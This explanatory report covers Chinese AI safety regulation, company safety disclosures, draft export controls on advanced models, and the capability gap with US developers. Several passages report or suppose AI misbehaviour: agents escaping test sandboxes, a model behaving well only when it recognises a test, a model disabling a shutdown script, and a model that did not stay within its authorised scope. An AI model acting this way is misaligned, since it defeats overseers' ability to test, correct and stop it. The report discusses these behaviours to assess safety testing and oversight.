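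The life-cycle safety standards that the NDRC announced on 3 November are still a plan. Officials intend to review the rules regularly and revise those that no longer fit practice, according to Báo Mới. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* cites Bloomberg's view that the plan shows officials are aware that AI could get out of control or help with cyberattacks. Developers will have to disclose risks and incidents, but the NDRC has not said in how much detail, to whom, or what happens if they don't.

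Some older laws already bind developers after something goes wrong. Since November 2025, companies that run networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they affect critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties*. If an agent escaped its test environment and damaged the laboratory's network, the laboratory would probably have to report it. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, also includes provisions on AI, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. A draft of the revision set a maximum fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which might worry a start-up but is small for Alibaba.

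| Instrument | Does it bind? | On whom? | What happens to a developer who ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | No | Advice to developers, providers and users | No direct penalty; regulators may judge the company by it |
| Xi's speech and Chen's article | Politically | Officials | Nothing, until officials turn them into rules |
| Agent guidelines of May 2026 | As policy; legal force unclear | Developers of agents | No penalty reported |
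| National standard for agents | Not yet; meant to be mandatory | Probably all who offer agents in China | Depends on the final text |
| Industry ministry's benchmark | No | Companies that take part | Nothing so far |
| Standards announced by the NDRC | Not yet | Developers and operators | Not announced |
| Cybersecurity Law and incident reporting | Yes | Companies that run networks | Fines and orders to correct the problem |

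The description of the framework as a yardstick in the first row comes from Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law. He told the state broadcaster CCTV in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can measure a company against it. He also expects companies that follow it to win more trust from customers. A developer that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot has good reason to follow the framework, even without the threat of a fine.

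### Whether a developer must prove that a model is safe to release

At the end of 2026, the filing tests apparently measure what a model says but not whether it has dangerous capabilities. To test for those capabilities, an evaluator would give the model tools and plenty of time, remove or get around its refusals, and see whether it could break into a practice network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. A model that refuses all 300 forbidden questions in a filing test could still be capable of both.

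Compliance Week's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) takes the more optimistic view in its title. The CAC can already keep a chatbot offline until the company fixes a problem. TC260, which writes both the filing tests and the frameworks, could add a dangerous-capability test to the filing standard, and provincial offices could refuse applications that lack the results. This would probably not require a new law, because companies already follow a standard that is officially only a recommendation.

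Officials have also described who might do the testing. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write Framework 3.0, says in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that the framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards already let developers hire outside assessors, and that they include a role for outside experts in auditing open models.

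Extending the filing tests would take more than adding a few questions. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That failure rate is tolerable for clumsy remarks about history, but far too high for instructions for making a nerve agent. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model tries to escape in one task out of every 1,000, a test of 1,000 independent tasks has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of recording no attempts. A model that recognises the test and behaves well during it would pass even more often.

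The filing procedure also applies too late to address some dangers, because it covers public services and exempts research and internal use. The break-outs in TC260's examples happened during testing, before a company would have needed approval. To catch such break-outs, regulators would need rules on how laboratories isolate their models during training and evaluation. The NDRC's planned standards could include these rules, since they are supposed to apply from the development stage.

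The more sceptical view is that officials have voiced concern about advanced AI faster than they have created enforceable duties. Some of the best evidence comes from officials themselves. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC, told CCTV that routine expert testing of safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, describes defences as still exploratory and says that testing AI for safety is harder than testing conventional networks and data. Officials would struggle to require safety tests while the methods are this undeveloped.

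The sceptics are right about the rules in force in late 2026, and the optimists are probably right that China could tighten them faster than most countries. The mandatory standard for agents should show which of these matters more. If it requires developers to test whether an agent can escape from a sandbox, and the CAC delays a popular product that fails, the existing procedure will have become a real check on dangerous capabilities. A developer could comply without learning much about what its agent can do if the standard requires only written policies and activity logs.

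### What companies promise and publish

Developers have no legal duty to test for these dangers, so much depends on what they choose to do. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. Their promises included testing their models by attacking them, protecting their data and infrastructure, and being more open about safety. The commitments contain no penalty for breaking them, though a company that does so may lose some reputation.

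Outsiders can rarely check whether developers keep them. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models, about 1%, had results available at or before launch.

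SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings about a particular model, such as its rate of harmful answers or its dangerous capabilities, and ignored general claims about safe training. A result counted only for the size of model tested. A company that tested its largest model and released five smaller versions would get credit for one out of six, so the 3.6% may understate how much testing the public can see. The firm warns that companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The count covers only Chinese companies, so it can't show whether American ones publish more. But it does show that customers and foreign governments usually have to rely on a Chinese developer's own assurances that its model is safe.

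DeepSeek says that it assesses its models and tests them with attacks during development. Like the official guidelines, its advice on agents includes limiting their permissions and requiring human approval for important operations, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks, how is China*. Mint also reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. Outsiders found this problem when the models were already public. Tests should catch such problems before release.

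The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025, calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found in June 2025 that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. It is a network of existing institutions, with a phone number and address at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

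CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, all members of the network, have tested for risks ranging from harm to China's image to whether a model would advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. China could therefore build a national testing programme out of institutions it already has, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. The network lets the government avoid choosing a lead institution, which makes it less clear who would tell a company such as DeepSeek that its model was too dangerous to release.

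Singer and colleagues think the government supports the Association mainly because it wants a role in international discussions. The experts involved seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, and some advise senior officials. They may have influenced the frameworks, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the American incidents TC260 cites.

### Making models safer without making them weaker

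Developers would have less reason to resist safety rules if safer models were just as capable. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has made building such models its research goal. Its scientists work on ordinary LLMs, while Zhu Songchun wants to replace LLMs with agents built around explicit values.

Yang, Lu and colleagues at the laboratory set out the idea in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). On a graph of safety against capability, a developer that improves both at the same rate moves along a 45-degree line. They think most current AI lies below this line because capability has grown faster than safety. They propose warning lines for systems that drift too far from it, and methods that would let people inspect and correct a model's reasoning before it acts.

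The "law" is a recommendation to developers, since nothing in nature makes safety and capability rise together. It is also hard to apply exactly because the two have no common unit, so changing the scale of either axis changes the angle of the line. If a model gains ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a test of harmful answers, the graph shows perfect balance only because both tests are scored out of 100. The idea is more useful as a demand that laboratories put more of their effort into safety as their models improve.

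In 2025 the laboratory published *SafeWork-R1*, a technical report on a model meant to show that this is possible. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that handles images as well as text. They first trained it on worked examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives higher rewards for better ones. Separate models (verifiers) scored the answers for safety, values and accurate knowledge. Because the rewards covered knowledge as well as safety, the model could not get a high score by refusing everything.

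The laboratory reports an average improvement of 46.54% over the original Qwen model on safety benchmarks, with no loss of general capability. If the gain is relative, a score of 60 out of 100 would rise to about 88. The laboratory also claims better safety scores than GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, both then leading American models. It repeated the method on three other models, one with only 7 billion parameters, so the result is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one Qwen model.

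This result is more encouraging than that of Huawei's retraining of DeepSeek-R1, which slightly reduced performance and often failed when users disguised their requests. But the laboratory that reported the results also designed the method, and its base model was well behind the leading models even in 2025. The laboratory also did not retrain the same model for the same time without the safety rewards, so the rewards might have reduced general ability while some of the extra training made up for the loss.

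The benchmarks also mostly measure whether a model gives harmful answers, which is close to what the CAC already tests. A model could score very well on them and still disable a shutdown script during a long programming task. To show that the method helps prevent loss of control, the laboratory would have to give SafeWork-R1 tools and long tasks, then count how often it breaks its limits compared with the original Qwen.

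## Control over the release and export of models

A Chinese developer loses control of a model, including its safety training, when it publishes the weights. Officials accepted this for years because open weights benefited China greatly. In October 2026 they proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced models.

### What China gained from open weights

Chinese developers were in a weak position when they began competing with ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a study by Stanford University's DigiChina and HAI, reports that Chinese commentators asked how they could compete with the United States. A little-known company with a slightly weaker model would have had trouble selling subscriptions against OpenAI, but it could release the model for free.

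ChinaTalk calls openness China's "secret sauce". Companies gave up revenue in return for users around the world and a recognised brand. They also gained trust, because outsiders could inspect the weights and the architecture. Foreign programmers built products on top of the models, which made the models harder to replace. Open weights also suit a company that is short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own hardware instead of the developer's.

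The state shared in these gains without paying for most of them. Alibaba's Qwen is among the most downloaded open-weight model families in the world. In China, the local governments and state-owned companies that rushed to adopt DeepSeek in 2025 could run its models without buying a licence. Models built on Chinese weights also inherit their political training, as the Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen showed.

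The same openness helps criminals, who can run a downloaded model privately and change its settings. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to a Bloomberg report by Ding and Anderson the following month.

### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The catalogue dates from 2001, and its revisions have usually concerned manufacturing. The introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) treats the last revision, which added battery technologies, as a sign of China's confidence that it leads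 the world in them.

The announcement's additions to the catalogue are only a draft, but the duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on the day of publication and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that came with such a duty, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license.

An exporter must register before doing any of the following:

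- transferring ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad
- authorising someone abroad to use it
- letting a foreign entity take over the technology's owner or controller
- anything else that MOFCOM later specifies.

The third item would cover a sale like that of Manus. Exports begun but not finished by 16 October also count. According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the exporter has to name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

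Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns companies not to confuse registration with a licence, or to treat the draft's bans as already in force. The firm counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed licensing requirements in AI. The table groups them by subject, following Akin's summary.

| Subject | Proposed ban on export | Proposed licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of the most advanced models |
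| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set thresholds |
| Cyber | AI that writes and mutates malicious code able to attack such systems | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Media and language | Some systems that verify synthetic media | Other detection systems, voiceprint recognition, translation of Chinese and minority languages |
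| Hardware | None | Certain AI and memory chip designs; methods for running clusters of over 10,000 AI chips |

"Core data" is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and "important data" is the class below it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes important data as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model can fall under these entries even if the data themselves never leave China. The draft exempts a model if important data make up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the model meets other conditions, such as not reproducing the data in its answers. If officials measure this share in tokens, 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token training run is 30 billion tokens, so a developer could include a lot of important data by accident and still stay within the limit.

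Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a Korean law firm's note dated 1 December, still describes the final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated two days later, also treats the additions as a proposal. So in early December, companies were registering exports under a list that officials could still change.

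### Three tests for the most advanced models

A model's core technology would need an export licence if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or reaches a "global leading" level of capability (能力达到全球领先水平). Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints (saved copies from the training run), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and inference more efficient.

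President Biden used the first threshold, 10²⁶, in a 2023 executive order, and California later put it into its AI law, SB 53. ChinaTalk reports that, based on Epoch AI estimates, no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October 2026. By the same estimates, four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, namely Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

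The name of one of them, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, gives its dimensions. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, but only 95 billion of them are active for any one token. This design, known as a mixture of experts, divides the network into many parts and uses only a few at a time. If Alibaba trained the model on 30 trillion tokens (an assumption), the same rule of thumb as for SpikingBrain gives a training compute of:

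6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Test | Threshold | Example model | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of the threshold | Not under this test |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | 2.4 trillion | Yes |
| "Global leading" level | World top 10 on some measure | Depends on the ranking and the date | Perhaps |

The first two results differ because only 95 billion of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters are active for each token. If all of them were active, training on the same 30 trillion tokens would take about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than four times the threshold. With the actual design, Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. That run would take 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips more than a year, on the same assumptions as the 77-day estimate for the largest Chinese runs.

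A rule based on compute alone would therefore miss the strongest models from developers who are short of chips. These developers use sparse designs to get more capability from each operation, so a low compute figure understates how strong their models are. The size test covers these models, which makes it more useful for China at present.

But a company can choose a model size below the threshold. Suppose a competitor trains a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, 120 billion of them active, on the same 30 trillion tokens. This takes about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter more than the example, and the model may well be more capable, yet it is below both numerical thresholds. The size test will also cover more models over time, since Alibaba said in September that it plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technology from the list, which would presumably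 mean raising the threshold every year or two.

The third test could close the loophole, but it is very broad. A model meets it by ranking in the global top 10 in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The draft does not name a ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree. A small model could need a licence because its training was unusually efficient. Akin notes that the ranking applies at the time of export, so a company could sign a contract for an unrestricted model that requires a licence by the time it is delivered.

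### Whether publishing weights is an export

A model can reach foreign users in several ways, whereas gallium has to be physically shipped out of China. In answers to journalists reprinted by ITHome, MOFCOM said the main question was whether restricted technology moves out of China. For a model that meets one of the three tests, the draft and these answers imply the following.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
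|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version running on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Company's own cloud abroad | Export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Installation on a customer's servers abroad | Export, ordinary licence |
| First publication of the weights | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

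MOFCOM listed open-sourcing among the technology exports that can get an automatic licence. This implies that publishing weights is an export, since a company would otherwise not need a licence, though the ministry did not say so outright. It described the procedure as 即报即出, which means roughly that the export can go ahead as soon as the company reports it.

The draft rule exempts technology that is already public. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, but the draft would not restrict its weights because Moonshot has already published them. Moonshot's unpublished training code would remain restricted. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

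Automatic licences are only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not use one to publish a model that falls under a ban. According to Akin, the exemption for public technology also covers the banned AI entries. That makes sense for malicious code that someone else has already put online. It would make much less sense if a company could publish banned technology itself and then claim the exemption, but the published summaries do not address this case.

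It is also unclear whether a company must now register before it publishes weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights as an example of authorising use abroad, and an open licence authorises everyone, including foreigners, to use them. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. According to Akin, it is not settled which activities companies must register.

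If the rules take effect as drafted, they will restrict closed models less than open ones. A company that keeps its weights in China and sells access through an API will need no licence, while one that releases the same model's weights will need at least an automatic licence. The extra burden is slight as long as approval is automatic. If officials begin to ask questions or withhold approvals, the easiest way to comply will be to stop publishing weights.

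The rules could also affect Chinese companies that sell through American clouds. Z.AI, for example, offers models on Amazon Web Services. Its GLM-5.3 is exempt because it is already public. But if its next model has more than 2 trillion parameters and Z.AI keeps the weights private, the company would probably need an ordinary licence to put a copy on Amazon's servers, because Amazon owns the infrastructure.

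### How companies changed their releases

Some developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights, so users cannot download or customise the full version. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Recent models from the three companies are weaker at attacking computer systems and better at defending them.

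The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the draft influenced these decisions. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement. American developers were already limiting access to their most cyber-capable models. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the cyber and biological abilities of models would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". A company that believes this has a reason to hold back its models even without an export ban.

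Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights is the hardest to interpret. The draft rules would give it an automatic licence to publish, so it cannot have withheld them simply because the rules forbid publication. It may doubt that the licence will be automatic in practice. It also runs a large cloud business, which earns more when customers have to rent a model instead of downloading it, so it may already have wanted to withhold the weights and found the draft a convenient time to do so.

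Reducing a model's offensive skills is a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A developer can leave material on attack methods out of the training data, so that the model never learns it well. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, calls this a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but says no method can completely remove the risk. Someone with the weights and a collection of attack code can train some of the missing skill back in. The method also makes the model less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. The three companies' reported changes are hard to compare because none came with a measurement of how much ability the model lost.

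### The reported inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

Export rules cover technology that leaves China, but regulators also worry about data leaving through AI companies. In September 2026, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over claims that they had sent users' queries to an American model.

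Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made the claims in a 154-page report published on 10 September. It alleged that people who questioned Moonshot's Kimi chatbot sometimes got answers from Claude, and that Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* (2026) puts the alleged scale at nearly 300,000 customer requests in ten days, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 12.1 million rerouted exchanges for DeepSeek in 14 days in July. Some of DeepSeek's traffic reportedly contained data connected to a Chinese municipal police system.

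The CAC sent officials to both companies' offices to interview executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. The regulator reportedly feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States in breach of Chinese data security law. All of these accounts rely on The Information's unnamed sources. The inquiry is credible, but officials have not confirmed it. The allegations behind it come from Anthropic, which competes with both companies but could see the traffic that reached its own servers.

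Anthropic also accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, but *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba is not the focus of the inquiry. If that is right, the CAC is more concerned about what Chinese users revealed than about distillation. The allegations also expose a weakness in the filing procedure, because the CAC's tests are of little use if a company later passes some questions to a foreign model that the CAC has never examined.

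### What Beijing wants from the export controls

MOFCOM says the AI controls are meant to prevent misuse, above all attacks on critical infrastructure. The bans on malicious code and the licence for tools that find vulnerabilities fit this explanation well, but the three tests for advanced models fit it badly. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters is not necessarily more dangerous than one with 1.9 trillion, and a model could become restricted because it ranks among the ten safest in the world. A foreign hacker could also keep using a restricted model through an API, though the provider could watch for suspicious requests and close the account.

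Protecting intellectual property explains more of the list, since training efficiency is a better reason to call a model valuable than to call it dangerous. The licence requirement also covers architecture, training methods, chip designs and techniques for running large clusters, which competitors would like to have. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) speak of preventing the outflow of core technologies. Global Times also complains, in *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, that US investment rules have pushed Chinese companies to relocate, citing an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States.

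The draft's automatic licence for giving the weights away is compatible with protecting intellectual property, because a competitor could learn more from the unpublished training data and code than from the finished model. Companies can continue to publish the weights, which they already share, while the draft controls the sale of the rest. Officials can also pursue this aim and security together. ChinaTalk cites a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping told a study session that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security" (关系国家安全).

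Beijing may also want something it can withhold as leverage in a dispute. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue of recent years as a list of dependencies that China could turn into weapons, mostly in rare earths, magnets and battery materials. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business, officials added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the new draft was "more than routine maintenance" and a signal that China would not stand still while relations with the West improved. MOFCOM says that the revision is routine and does not target any country.

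AI models give Beijing much less leverage than rare earths do. A carmaker that loses its supply of Chinese magnets may have to stop production, but a software company that loses access to the next Qwen can switch to an American model or keep using the version it has already downloaded. Beijing has more leverage over foreign acquisitions of Chinese AI companies, which would need its approval, and over poorer countries that cannot afford American services. MOFCOM has promised members of the World AI Cooperation Organization easier access to technology for training and joint projects, which it could later withdraw.

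Intellectual property is therefore the best explanation for the list as a whole, though misuse is the main reason for the cyber bans. The entries on minority languages, voiceprints and synthetic media probably have more to do with domestic security. Leverage looks like a useful by-product for now, but it would grow if Chinese models became the best available or if their developers stopped publishing weights. How MOFCOM handles the first application to publish a model with strong hacking skills will be better evidence of its priorities than its statements are. A quick automatic licence would mean that the ministry puts attracting foreign users ahead of preventing misuse, at least for models outside the bans.

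## Whether control slows China in the competition with US developers

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The Chinese government tests developers' chatbots, limits their access to foreign chips and makes some of their researchers ask permission to travel. These controls are a major cause of the gap only if they place burdens on Chinese developers that American ones do not face, those burdens delay or weaken Chinese models, and the effect is large compared with other causes, mainly US chip restrictions and American companies' defences against distillation.

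### How far behind Chinese developers are

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding an American model with the same score as a Chinese one and counting the months between their release dates. For example, Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, a score of 144.6 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's o4-mini, released on 16 April, scores 144.9, so V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind. The scores are uncertain, though. The low end of Epoch's range for V3.2 is 141.0, level with a model OpenAI released in January, which would make the gap ten months.

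Other organisations use different tests. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with American models in five fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking tasks. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's analysis of scores on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. Tom's Hardware gives late November scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models across a wide range of benchmarks.

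| Estimate | Latest data | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | December 2025 | General capability, average since 2023 | Seven months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics | About eight months |
| UK AISI | June 2026 | Cyber tasks only | Four to seven months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | September 2026 | LiveBench score | 3% |
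| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Intelligence Index | 18 points (65 against 47) |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results made V4 look about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some unpublished ones. V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a published mathematics contest, but on an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests and choose which results to report, so the unpublished tests are better evidence.

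CAISI combines its tests with a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θᵢ and each task as a question with difficulty δⱼ, and estimates the chance of success as:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

The function σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. On the scale CAISI publishes, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4's (3^2.3). On a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

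The 3% gap on LiveBench looks much smaller partly because both scores are high. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. If the maximum is 100, DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's. The percentage also doesn't measure how many months of work the difference represents. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, repeated the figure as the lowest on record. But Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst behind the figure, cautioned that rankings shift, and only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

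The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, because American capability has risen in jumps. For most of 2025, UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months on cyber tasks. By June 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on short tasks and a seven-month-old one on simulated attacks against whole networks. But both American models came out before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest advances UK AISI had seen.

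A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the new American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The assessment does not estimate the gap in months.

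Artificial Analysis' ranking changed in a similar way. Kimi K3 was third when it came out in July, behind two American models, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). By late November its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had meanwhile added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, so only part of the change reflects Chinese models falling further behind.

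Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts China's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the US model Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI (2026) also reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but that figure includes models from any country, so it doesn't measure the gap between China and the US.

Release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It adds about two months to the gap for this reason, though this is one person's estimate. A gap of about seven months between public releases fits most of the general evidence up to September 2026, and the gap may have grown since then.

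The size of the gap isn't enough to identify its cause. Beijing's controls and Washington's restrictions both changed several times over the period Epoch covers, so either could have widened the gap in a given year.

### Burdens in law and in practice

Chinese developers face a heavier legal burden before release. A public chatbot must pass the filing procedure, and the largest models may soon also need an export licence. The United States has no national equivalent of filing. Six American companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). New York's law on frontier models does not take effect until January 2027.

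American developers also hold models back without being legally ordered to. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The next month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If ChinaTalk is right about typical release habits, an American model may wait longer between the end of training and launch than a Chinese model that has to satisfy a regulator.

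Chinese and American developers also do different work before a launch. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to. To measure the American models' full abilities, the institutes had to switch off safeguards that stay on in the public versions. A Chinese developer must spend time on questions about Party history that an American one can ignore, but it can apparently release a model with weaker safeguards against use in hacking.

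This weakens the first part of the argument without refuting it. A Chinese company must file even when a competitor gets ahead, whereas OpenAI can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. American developers also don't need travel approval, and their government does not discourage them from buying Nvidia chips.

### Delays that lead back to Beijing

DeepSeek's R2 is the clearest case with known dates of a model that Chinese policy may have delayed. Officials pressed DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, but only informally and without a binding rule. Published accounts disagree about what caused the delay, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many months the company lost to the failed training runs.

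Tencent and Moonshot decided to reduce the cyber abilities of their November releases, and export policy may have influenced those decisions. The models probably score lower on hacking tests than they could have, which adds to the measured gap with US models in hacking ability.

The delay from filing is harder to assess because the CAC publishes approvals but not waiting times. A developer that expects three months of tests can also plan for them, so the delay would never show up as a missed launch date. Moonshot still released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so its obligations at home did not prevent a six-month cycle, though the cycle might have been five months without them.

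Political training lowers measured performance only slightly, if at all. In Huawei's own test, extra content controls reduced performance by less than 1%. The restrictions on researchers are too recent to have had much effect on models released in 2026.

### Computing power and the new US rule

The effects of the other causes are easier to estimate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calculated that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk reports that IFP would expect this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. IFP thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measures. 80,000 Hours' *China's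 AI runs on American chips* (2026) uses the same figures for the gap and the difference in computing power.

IFP's figures also allow a rough comparison with the cost of Chinese controls. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth about 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If that relationship holds for smaller changes, then:

delay in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(computing power without the restriction ÷ computing power with it)

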